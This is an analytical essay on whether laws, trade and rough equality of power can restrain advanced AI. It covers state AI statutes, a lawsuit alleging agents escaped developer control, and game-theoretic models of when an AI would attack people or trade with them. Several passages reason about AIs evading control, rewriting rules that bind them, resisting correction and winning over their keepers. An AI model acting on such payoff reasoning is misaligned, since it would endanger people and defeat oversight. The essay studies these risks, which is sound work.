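Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modeled on similar bills in California and New York. The law adds annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). It takes effect in 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

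New York is also preparing to enforce its law. The state attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is about two days' revenue for a company that barely meets the law's revenue threshold. If a safety measure would delay a profitable product by a month, a company that cared only about the fine might reasonably skip the measure and pay it.

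But courts have stronger tools than fines, as California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. It also wants the court to stop the alleged violations and make the company give up any profits from them. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, while an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more.

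California also alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, anyone relying on the company's public statements to detect such incidents would have known of about a third of them.

Nobody has sued the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. They have no money and no legal standing, and a court order would have no effect on them unless OpenAI carried it out. The three state laws likewise place their duties on the developer, even though, as Kolt notes, SB 53 and RAISE both refer to a model doing things that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. RAISE also lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways it could contribute to a catastrophe. The legislators plainly saw that developers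 might lose control, but they mostly require planning, disclosure and reporting. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a developer that noticed a similar attack in its first minute could wait until it was over to report it and still meet New York's deadline.

The laws bind the developer and assume that the developer can control the AI. An auditor in Illinois may find that a company's controls are weak, which is useful, but someone still has to invent better ones. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would address the developer's control of the AI more directly, though the state would still depend on the switch working.

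Salib and Goldstein expect laws that hold humans accountable to fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. This is right about an AI that has already escaped, since bankrupting its developer would not affect the escaped copies. It is less persuasive about the period before an escape, when a state that can enforce its laws against a developer can forbid it to build a dangerous system. Such a ban requires power over people and companies but not over the AI. Salib and Goldstein agree that it might be wise if it were feasible, but see political, geostrategic and practical obstacles. Those obstacles are serious, but they come from conflicts among humans and would exist even if AIs never became more powerful than people.

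### Must the overseer understand the overseen?

Even a state with full legal authority over AI has to judge whether an AI is behaving properly. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, meaning that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind and reach. To find out what depends on this assumption, Rost applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty.

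| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| **Accountability** | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| **Corrigibility** | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but might yield to technical progress |
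| **Non-domination** | Can people contest its decisions, so that it has no unchecked power over them? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| **Subsidiarity** | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot do the job? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| **Institutional resilience** | Can the rest of government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

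Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the capability gap itself and would persist however people built the system. Subsidiarity fails because an AI that outperforms every human institution will keep attracting new tasks, but courts could enforce fixed limits on its mandate. Resilience fails because a single AI is a single point of failure, but having several AIs check one another might fix this.

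Rost sees no comparable fix for legitimacy or non-domination. Legitimacy suffers if citizens cannot follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it. Non-domination suffers even if the AI is perfectly kind, because it depends on whether the AI *could* interfere in people's lives as it pleased.

The most useful part of the argument for containment is its account of how these checks fail together. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to evaluate what the governing body does. If people lose that ability, all three weaken at once. With a central bank, one check can be weak while the others still work. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint somebody else.

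If three independent checks each miss 20 percent of abuses, all three will miss the same abuse only 0.8 percent of the time. But if the checks all rely on the same reviewers, and those reviewers cannot understand what they are reading, all three may miss the same 20 percent. An abuse would then be 25 times more likely to go undetected.

Rost tests an AI that governs people, whereas containment has people governing an AI, so only some of the results carry over. A contained AI would easily understand human reasons for a rule, which removes most of the problem of legitimacy as Rost describes it. Subsidiarity matters little unless the AI holds public office. Accountability and corrigibility carry over almost unchanged, because overseers still have to see what the AI does, question it, punish it and shut it down. Seeing and questioning provide the detection in the deterrence condition, and the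 ability to impose consequences provides the penalty. If detection and penalty both depend on the same understanding, they will fall together, as in the table of invented figures above. Rost expects checks to fail together wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for interpreting the system improve.

Containment is in one way harder than the case Rost considers, because Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, and people contain an AI partly because they cannot be sure of that. Rost's discussion of corrigibility therefore applies more strongly to containment. A superintelligent AI might accept correction because it values doing so, but this explanation relies on the AI's own aims. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. Or it might not be capable enough to resist, which contradicts the assumption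 that it is superintelligent. Rost also allows that an AI might reason its way to accepting correction in order to keep people's trust.

One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so an AI cleverer than everyone was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same tests. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while algorithmic sentencing does poorly on legitimacy. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show that overseers must always understand the reasoning of those they oversee. They can sometimes judge results instead, just as a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. Rost accepts part of this and suggests restricting a governing AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. Having overseers with minds comparable to the AI's matters most where people can evaluate a decision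 only by following the reasons for it.

### When AIs use the law and help to write it

Deterrence theory usually treats the offender, the legislator and the police as different people. Kolt argues that AI agents will play all these roles. They are already subjects of law in practice, if not formally. In one of Kolt's examples, a founder sets several agents to work on a startup. One collects data from websites and may breach their terms of use, another borrows designs from patent databases, and another writes forecasts that may amount to fraud. A human who did these things could face a lawsuit, but the agents have no legal personality. It may also be hard to hold the founder responsible for what they did unsupervised.

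The same agents might use the law by buying data under a contract or suing a supplier that failed to deliver. They would need legal standing to do this themselves, but Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can already hire people to act for them.

AIs are also starting to help write laws and other rules. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it to research and draft opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behavior. Kolt worries that an AI with influence over the rules that apply to it could loosen them, for instance by relaxing cryptocurrency regulations that hinder its transactions. It would then not need to hide what it did or escape a penalty, because the act would be legal.

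AI enforcers could create a similar problem. Kolt points out that many agents will probably run on the same few models and share those models' values and flaws. If one copy of a model drafts a regulation, a second checks for violations and a third is the suspect, all three may share one point of view.

AIs may also need law less than people do. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), the abstract of a public-law lecture, argues that general rules help people cope with limited memory, bias and the difficulty of coordinating in large numbers. Agents without those limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. Kolt would prefer AIs that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct and not just as a list of penalties, but that restraint would come from the AIs themselves.

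Governments have some experience regulating corporations, which are more capable than any individual. Kolt calls the record mixed and notes that corporations have used their legal status to shape the law for their own purposes. This complicates the proposal to give AIs property and contracts so that courts have something to take away, because AIs could spend those same assets on lobbying to abolish the fines.

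## Why rules bind people: rough equality of strength

Several philosophers have argued that rules bind people because people are roughly equal in strength. That explanation would not cover a machine much stronger than everyone else. It therefore weakens the usual reason for thinking that rules could restrain an AI, which is that laws already bind geniuses, boxers and billionaires, all far more capable than average in some way.

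### Hobbes and the sleeping strongman

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that differences in strength and quickness matter little, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". A weaker man can kill a strong man who is asleep, and three weaker men can overpower him while he is awake. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body.

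Two people are equal in Hobbes's sense if each can kill the other, even if one is stronger. Neither can make himself safe through his own strength, so both have a reason to accept a common power that protects them. Hobbes held that without a common power there is no law, and therefore nothing is unjust.

No lone attacker could secretly destroy an AI that does not sleep and has copies in several countries, but a large alliance of governments and companies might still find every copy and switch it off. Hobbes's argument could therefore apply to an AI stronger than any one person or company, as the coalition reading of the assumption allows. It would stop applying if the AI could withstand everyone at once.

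### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume, in "Of Justice", a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he meant mainly the rules about property and promises. He supported the claim by imagining situations in which those rules would be useless. Nobody would need property if nature gave everyone everything they wanted, or if people cared about their neighbors as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owns it.

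Hume then imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. They would have to hand over anything we wanted, and only our kindness would restrain us.

Today's AI systems are roughly in the position of these creatures, since their makers own them and may delete them. In the objection to containment, the roles are reversed. If people could neither resist an AI nor make it feel their resentment, the AI would gain nothing by respecting their property, and they would keep their houses and power stations only while it allowed them to.

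In another of Hume's cases, each person can survive and reproduce alone and never deals with anyone else. These people would have no use for justice even if they were equally strong. Rules therefore depend on people dealing with one another as well as on their being roughly equal in strength.

Hume's historical examples suggest that kindness is a poor substitute for justice. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to see themselves in the position of the creatures' masters, and that they abandoned both justice and humanity. He also thought that men, if united, were strong enough everywhere to keep women in something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the alliance through charm and persuasion. His explanation is patronizing, but a group strong enough to dominate can still fail to do so because the weaker side wins over some of its members. People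 might divide a group of powerful AIs this way, and a contained AI might also win over some of its keepers.

### Hart and the arithmetic of enforcement

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed five facts about people that give them reason to have rules if they want to survive. He called these facts truisms but stressed that some could have been otherwise and might one day change. The last column of the table describes how they might change with an advanced AI.

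| Hart's fact | Why it gives people a reason for rules | How an advanced AI might differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | People can easily injure one another, so all gain from a ban on violence | It could survive the loss of many copies |
| **Approximate equality** | Nobody can dominate the rest for long without help | It could be much stronger than any person or group |
| **Limited altruism** | People are neither angels, who would need no rules, nor devils, who would ignore them | Its aims could be closer to either extreme |
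| **Limited resources** | Food and shelter are scarce, so people need property and promises | It would still need scarce chips and electricity |
| **Limited understanding and willpower** | Some people will cheat even though they benefit from the rules, so sanctions are necessary | It might pursue its long-term interests more consistently |

Scarcity alone would not make an AI respect human property. An AI short of chips would have a reason to want rules that protect the ones it has, but only against those who could otherwise take them.

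Hart thought that approximate equality, more than any of the other facts, showed why people need a system of mutual restraint. It also makes enforcement possible. In his view, most people obey the law voluntarily rather than from fear of punishment, and punishment assures them that cheats will not take advantage of them. This works because the people who support the rules are usually stronger than those who break them.

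Suppose a town has 100 people with a strength of 1 each, of whom 90 keep the rules and 10 try to cheat. The rule-keepers are nine times as strong as the cheats. If one cheat had a strength of 100, the cheats would outmatch the rule-keepers 109 to 90, and enforcement would fail even though nine in ten people still supported the rules. If the strong person were a rule-keeper instead, the rule-keepers would outmatch the cheats 189 to 10 and could enforce the rules more easily than before. But they would depend on that one member, and would be outmatched if he or she defected.

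Hart expected that under such inequality the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". Rival strongmen might sometimes fight, but the risk of defeat could keep an uneasy peace between them, and they might accept rules on matters not worth a fight. Rules could therefore survive great inequality, but the strong would make them mainly for dealing with one another. If several AIs were each much stronger than humanity, they might have good reasons to respect one another's property but no comparable reason to respect ours.

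Hart's real-world example of unequal strength was states, which are much less equal than people. He thought that these differences had for centuries made organized sanctions impossible and kept international law out of matters that states consider vital. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, points out that Hart still counted international law as genuine law, though different in important respects from a country's domestic law. Powerful states follow many rules about mail, aviation and diplomats, but they have also broken treaties when the balance of power shifted. An AI might similarly obey thousands of minor regulations and still break the one that forbade it to copy itself. A long record of obedience would then be weak evidence that it would obey the most important rule.

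### Gauthier and the price of coercion

David Gauthier made the argument more exact in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which treats moral rules as a bargain among self-interested people. Each person accepts limits on their actions because everyone gains if everyone accepts them. Gauthier thought such a bargain requires people whose abilities are roughly equal or complementary. If their abilities are very unequal, the stronger may do best by coercing the weaker, and he accepted that his theory would then give the stronger no reason to refrain.

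Some invented numbers show how equal the parties have to be. Suppose that two people working together produce 100 and share it equally. The stronger could instead force the weaker to work, and take 90. If the weaker can cause losses of 60 through sabotage and attempts to escape, coercion leaves the stronger with 30, which is less than the 50 from cooperation. If the weaker can cause losses of only 20, coercion leaves the stronger with 70. The two options are equal when the losses are 40. The weaker party therefore has to be able to cause enough damage to make coercion worse than cooperation, even if it could not win a fight. It could also lose its protection while it can still do a lot of damage, because with losses of 39 the stronger already gets 51 from coercion.

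Gauthier also told a story about masters who grow tired of paying for the force that keeps their slaves working. They offer to free the slaves and treat them better if the slaves will go on serving voluntarily. Both sides would gain, since nobody would have to pay for whips and guards. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because only the threat of force had made the offer attractive. Similarly, an AI might agree to work on poor terms because its makers could otherwise delete it, but it would have no reason to keep to those terms once they no longer could.

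### Explaining rules and justifying them

These philosophers can seem to claim both that roughly equal people keep rules because they would suffer if everyone stopped, and that people owe justice only to their rough equals. The first claim is an explanation and the second is a justification. Hume makes both about his imaginary creatures, writing that we would be under no restraint of justice toward them and that such restraints would never arise because they would be useless.

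A person can accept the explanation and reject the justification. For example, someone may believe that slavery was always a terrible injustice and also that it lasted because the slaves were not strong enough to end it.

Hume's theory bears on whether containment would work only as an explanation of why people follow rules, because what an AI owes people doesn't determine how it will treat them. It could owe them fair treatment and not give it, or owe them nothing under Hume's theory and still treat them well. Even sound moral objections to the idea that might makes right are therefore not evidence that an AI would obey human rules.

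Rough equality explains only part of why people follow rules. Hart was describing people's reasons for accepting rules, which he distinguished from causes such as upbringing. He also thought that some people obey because they calculate that it benefits them, some because they care about others, and some because they respect the rules for their own sake. Most adults refrain from robbing frail neighbors for reasons other than their relative strength.

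The argument against containment therefore has a gap. Hobbes, Hume and Hart give good reason to think that rough equality is enough to give people a reason to keep rules. But to show that rules would fail with a much stronger AI, a critic of containment has to show that equality, or something like it, is necessary. The obvious test is how people treat those who cannot hurt them.

### Why people protect the weak

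Children are one counterexample. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that children take no part in making the law but can still have rights under it. She thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the rules of the strong might protect the weak, but the weak cannot depend on this.

Baier also argues that Hume was really thinking about women. Hume's earlier *Treatise* had not made equality of power a condition of justice, but it had discussed the special duties of chastity that society placed on women. That discussion raised the question of whether women had agreed to those duties or men had imposed them.

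Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) goes further and rejects the idea of justice as a bargain for mutual advantage among rough equals. She argues that this idea leaves out people with serious disabilities, people in poor countries and animals, or adds them as an afterthought. In her view, people also cooperate out of compassion and a love of justice, and a theory of justice should start from what each individual needs for a decent life.

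Societies protect many individuals who could never defend themselves, so the critics are right that the protected need not be as strong as everyone else. But they depend on others for protection. For example, a baby cannot resist a violent father, but if he hurts it, a neighbor may call the police, who can overpower him. The neighbor probably acts from sympathy, and may also have children who need the same protection. The baby is safe because third parties care about it and are strong enough to stop the father.

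Disabled people also rely partly on others' sympathy and partly on the fact that anyone may become disabled. But unlike Hume's creatures, many have considerable power of their own. In 1977 disabled activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, with outside allies bringing them food, and the government signed the antidiscrimination rules they wanted.

Animals are a better test of sympathy, because they will never vote, organize or grow up. Many countries punish people who are cruel to dogs but allow farmers to confine pigs in ways that would horrify most dog owners. Sympathy seems to protect animals best when people have to give up little for it. Laws against cruelty still need enforcement, which works because people who care about dogs can call on a state stronger than any abuser.

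In all these cases, the people who protect the weak are together at least as strong as those who threaten them. If an AI became stronger than all of humanity, no group of humans could protect the rest the way the police protect the baby. Other AIs might, which would be a form of the coalition reading. The AI might also have sympathy for people, but then it would be restraining itself. This account is hardest to apply when the stronger side obeys the weaker, as armies do when they take orders from civilians.

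### What happens when one player can punish harder

Researchers have tested some of these ideas in laboratory games that give players unequal power to punish each other. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, recruited 120 people in London to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. If both players cooperated in a round, each earned 1 unit. If only one cooperated, that player lost 2 and the other gained 3. If neither cooperated, both got nothing. Each player could then pay 1 unit to fine the other. A weak player's fine took away 1 unit and a strong player's took away 4.

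Everyone played one 50-round game against somebody of the same type and one against somebody of the other type. Players could also sit out a round, so a strong player could not force a weak one to keep playing on bad terms.

Cheating a cooperative partner earned a player 3 units instead of 1. A weak partner's fine reduced the 3 units to 2, so cheating still earned more than cooperating in that round. A strong partner's fine turned the gain into a loss of 1. If only fear of punishment mattered, strong players should have cheated weak partners much more often than strong ones. The table shows the share of rounds in which players cooperated, excluding rounds that either player sat out.

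| Player | Partner | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Strong | 84% |
| **Strong** | Weak | 78% |
| **Weak** | Strong | 77% |
| **Weak** | Weak | 70% |

Both types cooperated more with strong partners, so power made some difference. But strong players still cooperated with weak partners in more than three-quarters of rounds. In unequal pairs, the two sides cooperated almost equally often.

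The fines themselves did not increase cooperation. Players who had cheated switched to cooperating 48 percent of the time if their partner had cooperated in that round, but only 10 percent of the time if the partner had also cheated. A fine from a cooperating partner did not raise the rate further, and when both players were strong, it lowered the rate from 71 percent to 22 percent. Players sometimes retaliated against strong partners who had fined them, but Bone and colleagues recorded no retaliation against weak ones.

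Bone, Wallace and colleagues wondered whether fines had failed because players could only cooperate fully or not at all. In a second experiment, reported in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), they let 120 students choose how long to cooperate in each round, from zero to five seconds. Strong players' fines now took away 6 units. The median weak player chose about 2.5 seconds with a weak partner and 3.3 with a strong one. Strong players chose about 3.2 seconds with weak partners and 3.9 with strong ones.

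Fines again had no clear effect on what players did next. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of a heavy fine may encourage cooperation even if the fine itself does not. That would fit Hart's view that punishment backs up the rules but is not the normal reason people obey them. If so, a party that lost its power to punish would lose some of the other side's cooperation, though perhaps not most of it.

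### One enforcer for the whole group

Hart's argument concerns whole societies, so experiments with larger groups are closer to it. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) used a *public-goods game*, in which players contribute money to a shared account that benefits everyone, but each earns more by letting the others contribute. After seeing the contributions, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings.

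In four versions of the game, one member of each group of four could punish more effectively than the other three. In two others, everyone had the same power. Before the experiment, Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons why a strong player might help or hurt the group. A strong player might keep order alone and save the others from arguing over who should do it. But that player would also have less to fear from the others and might stop contributing, and the group would suffer if the player had no interest in enforcing anything.

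On average, the unequal groups cooperated as well as the equal ones. The strong players punished more than the weak ones and ended up with more money. According to the published article, the strong players contributed about as much as the others, though Nikiforakis and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that they contributed less. The unequal groups did well partly because their strongest members chose to support the rule, like the strong individual who joins the rule-keepers in the imaginary town.

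In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) removed the remaining check on the strong player. They divided 384 participants into 96 groups of four and randomly picked one member of each group to be its only punisher for all 30 rounds. This player could punish for free, and nobody could punish back. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, and each token put into the shared account paid each of the four members half a token.

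If everyone contributes 20 tokens, each player ends the round with 40. If the punisher contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the punisher ends with 50 and the others with 30 each. The punisher therefore does best by forcing everyone else to follow a rule that the punisher ignores.

Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher penalized somebody for contributing more than the punisher had, for example by penalizing a contribution of 18 tokens out of 20 after giving only 5. By this measure, 83 percent of punishers abused their power at least once, and abuse generally increased over the 30 rounds. The punishers did enforce quite a demanding rule, since the median punisher penalized even contributions of 15 tokens.

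This experiment is probably the best laboratory version of Hume's creatures. Great inequality left the rule in place but made it bind the weak much more than the strong. People who hope that law will restrain a superior AI need the law to bind the stronger party, which would be the AI.

Encouragingly, powerful punishers came closer to following the rule they enforced when others could see what they contributed. Some punishers had 30 penalty tokens to use in each round, enough to deter everyone from contributing nothing. Others had 120, enough to wipe out everybody's earnings. Some groups could see what the punisher contributed, and others could see only the total. Among punishers with 120 tokens, the average gap between the rule they enforced and their own contribution was 8.5 tokens when their contributions were hidden and 4.0 when they were visible. With 30 tokens, visibility made no significant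 difference to the average gap. The other players could do nothing with the information, so the powerful punishers were probably responding to something like shame or concern for their image, which an AI might not have.

### Small stakes and human players

People can even be kinder to others when they have complete power over them. In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) describes a modified version in which proposers offered less as the other player's power declined, but more again once that player had none. The change came from how proposers saw the situation. This looks much like Hume's distinction between bargaining with those who can resist and showing humanity to those who cannot. If an AI had similar feelings, people might be in most danger while they could still resist a little.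 But the experiment studied human feelings, and nothing in it suggests an AI would share them.

*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* reports a gloomier result from computer models without such feelings, in which the more successful of the competing strategies spread. Cooperation declined as power became more unequal, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in a related game. One likely reason for the difference from the London experiments is that power in these simulations affected how players shared the benefits of cooperation, while in London it affected only the size of the fines. Strong and weak players in London earned the same when both cooperated.

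People may also adjust poorly to losing power. *Power gained, power lost* (2008) reports four experiments in which players moved between ultimatum games, where the other player can refuse an offer, and dictator games, where the other player cannot. Players demanded much more when they gained power but hardly reduced their demands when they lost it. If governments and companies behaved like this, they might keep making demands of an AI after losing the power to enforce them.

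The stakes in all these games were small, and players with more to fear might well have behaved differently. In the first London experiment, a strong player's fine cost the other player 24 pence, and the average participant took home £16.69. Bone and colleagues compare their players with cleaner fish, small fish that eat parasites off larger ones. Male cleaners chase the smaller females for cheating, and the females never retaliate, perhaps because a fight could kill them. The researchers called the human players "type 1" and "type 2" instead of strong and weak, and the players faced a fixed fine that could not escalate.

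The games are good evidence that people often keep cooperating when one can punish four or six times as hard as another. They are much weaker evidence about an AI, because the strong players were human and had probably learned much the same ideas of fairness as the weak ones.

The strong players also needed the weak ones. In the 2015 experiment, players could earn money only from rounds with their partner, and a partner who felt cheated could cheat in return or sit out. If one player went bankrupt, the game ended for both, so a strong player who ruined a weak one could earn nothing more.

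## Trade as a restraint between near equals

Salib and Goldstein want the law to put AIs in a position like that of the strong players in London, so that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose valuable trading partners. What people can offer in trade would then protect them, as well as the damage they can do. The protection from trade could matter a great deal once people can no longer be sure of winning a fight.

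### From one large gamble to many small exchanges

Salib and Goldstein describe present law as a prisoner's dilemma in which peace is worth 3,000 to each side, mutual attack is worth 1,000 to each, and a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. These figures rest on four assumptions about war: the winner takes resources the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, striking first is better than defending, and two attacks destroy more than one.

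Current law also encourages companies to risk shutting down a misaligned AI. The company gets the whole benefit, but the AI may retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company.

An obvious remedy is a treaty in which people promise not to shut the AI down and the AI promises not to attack. No court could enforce it, because a deleted AI could not sue, and a successful attack by the AI would leave no court to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it.

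A legal right not to be deleted does little better, because whatever it gives the AI comes out of what people would otherwise get. An exploited AI will obey only if it receives more than 1,000, and people have to keep more than 3,000 or they would do better by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if war were a little more destructive and the total were 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could meet both conditions.

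Salib and Goldstein turn instead to ordinary commerce, which increases the total value available to both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Even this small bargain is a prisoner's dilemma if nobody can enforce it, because whoever receives first can refuse to give anything in return. The table gives the payoffs they use for one exchange.

| | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
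|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the bargain** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **Only one cheats** | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| **Both cheat** | 1 each | 1 each |

Without contracts, a trader who cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner also cheats. With contracts, the victim can sue, and the cheat has to pay damages and legal costs. An honest trader then gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner is honest, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner cheats. A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine because the court will still exist if somebody breaks the contract.

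An attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and an exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but an attack ends the game, while trade can be repeated. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trading then earns more than any other strategy, for people as well as for the AI.

### The rights that trade requires

Contracts would help an AI little if its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, so Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs own property. A third right, to bring *tort* claims, would let AIs sue people who damage them or their property. Without it, people could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted their terms.

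One of their footnotes gives a historical example of how trade can suffer without such protection. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of its victims, many of them wealthy merchants suspected of secretly practicing Judaism, and used those assets to find more victims. Foreign merchants could not recover what an imprisoned merchant owed them, so they became reluctant to do business even with Portuguese merchants who were free.

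Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have. They oppose a right to reproduce, because AIs can copy themselves so easily that they might soon outnumber people. They also oppose a general right to privacy, because war is more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. They leave open whether AIs should vote. Noncitizen immigrants and foreign corporations already trade without a vote, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that trading becomes pointless.

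The podcast host Daniel Filan asked Salib in the interview *44* whether reputation could serve the same purpose without new laws. Salib agreed that reputation matters, but thought it works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly. He asked Filan to imagine Apple trying to do business in the position an AI is in now, where anyone who had its bank passwords could lawfully take its money.

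The proposal would cost AI companies a great deal. Salib accepts that an AI with these rights could not be forced to stay on its maker's computers or to work only on its maker's orders, and that companies might then stop building such systems or move to another country. One compromise would require the AI to pay its maker a share of its revenue until the maker had earned a large but limited return. Salib concedes that even this would discourage some trade, and could lead the AI to attack if the choice was already close.

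### What happens when the future counts for less

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and suggest in a footnote that adding it would generally just mean trade needed more rounds to win. Salib told Filan that the model was very simple and acknowledged that the real world would not have just two players with no discount rate.

Their article does not include the following calculations. As before, δ is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches the attack's 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, the footnote is right, because trade overtakes the attack after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. But if δ is 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

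How patient the AI must be to meet the 0.9994 threshold depends on how often the two sides trade. With one exchange a day, it would have to value a payoff a year away at 80 percent or more of the same payoff today. With one exchange a year, it would have to value it at 99.94 percent or more, which requires far more patience than most investors have. If 1,000 exchanges worth 3 each took place every day, the AI could value tomorrow's payoffs at less than half of today's and still prefer trade. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, so impatience need not ruin their proposal. Whether trade restrains the AI depends mainly on how much trade is worth per year compared with what the AI could seize, and nobody has measured either quantity.

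### What happens when the attack may fail

The figure of 5,000 already allows for some risk of defeat. Separating the prize from the odds is more informative, because the odds change as an AI gains power. Suppose instead that an AI that attacks gets 5,000 if it wins, with probability *w*, and nothing if it loses. It prefers trade as long as 5,000 × *w* is no more than trade is worth. The table shows the highest chance of winning at which trade still restrains the AI.

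| | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each exchange worth 3** | 6% | 60% | Any chance |
| **Each exchange worth 1** | 2% | 20% | Any chance |

At δ = 0.999, an AI that gains 3 from each exchange would attack if its chance of winning exceeded 60 percent. If the gain fell to 1, trade would be worth only 1,000 and the threshold would fall to 20 percent. The AI could therefore become dangerous without getting stronger if people had less to sell. In the last column, trade is worth at least 10,000, so the AI would keep trading even if it were certain to win.

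*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) includes discounting but assumes that the AI's attack always succeeds, so it models an AI that people can no longer defeat. The middle column shows that an AI may have reason to attack well before it becomes that powerful.

People could also have reason to attack. Suppose they would also get 5,000 for winning, they win whenever the AI loses, and the odds don't depend on who starts. At δ = 0.999 and 3 per exchange, people, like the AI, prefer trade only if their chance of winning is at most 60 percent. Both sides therefore prefer trade only if the AI's chance is between 40 and 60 percent. If the AI's chance is 30 percent, it prefers trade, but people expect 3,500 from attacking and 3,000 from trading. If each exchange is worth only 1, at least one side always prefers war, because trade is worth 1,000 and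 a side with at least an even chance of winning expects at least 2,500 from attacking.

On these figures, trade restrains only near equals unless it is very valuable. In the last column of the table, it is valuable enough to restrain much less equal parties. A first-strike advantage, which Salib and Goldstein assume, would narrow the safe range.

### Why 1,667 rounds do not make peace secure

In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when it attacks. An AI that had already earned 4,998 from 1,666 exchanges would therefore gain only 2 more by attacking, as if it had to hand back its earlier earnings. That seems wrong, since a victorious AI would keep its computers and whatever it had already achieved with them. If it keeps its earnings, it faces the same choice in every round between a prize of 5,000 and the value of future trade, so it has no reason to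 become more peaceful after round 1,667.

The three-round example in their appendix shows the difference most clearly. Each round of trade is worth 4, and a one-sided attack is worth 10 in total. An AI that trades for all three rounds gets 12, which is more than the 10 it would get by attacking at the start. But if it trades for two rounds and attacks in the last, it keeps the 8 it has already earned and ends with 18, so it attacks. People who foresee this have a reason to attack in the second round, which gives the AI a reason to attack in the first.

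Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in another footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. As Salib told Filan, if both sides can predict a date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile, they will expect war then and therefore fight now. To avoid this, it must not be *obvious* that trade will end. Filan asked, half joking, whether people should then avoid looking into the question. A convincing economic forecast could start a war, which is awkward for the proposal, but Salib thinks that, on balance, people should want to know more.

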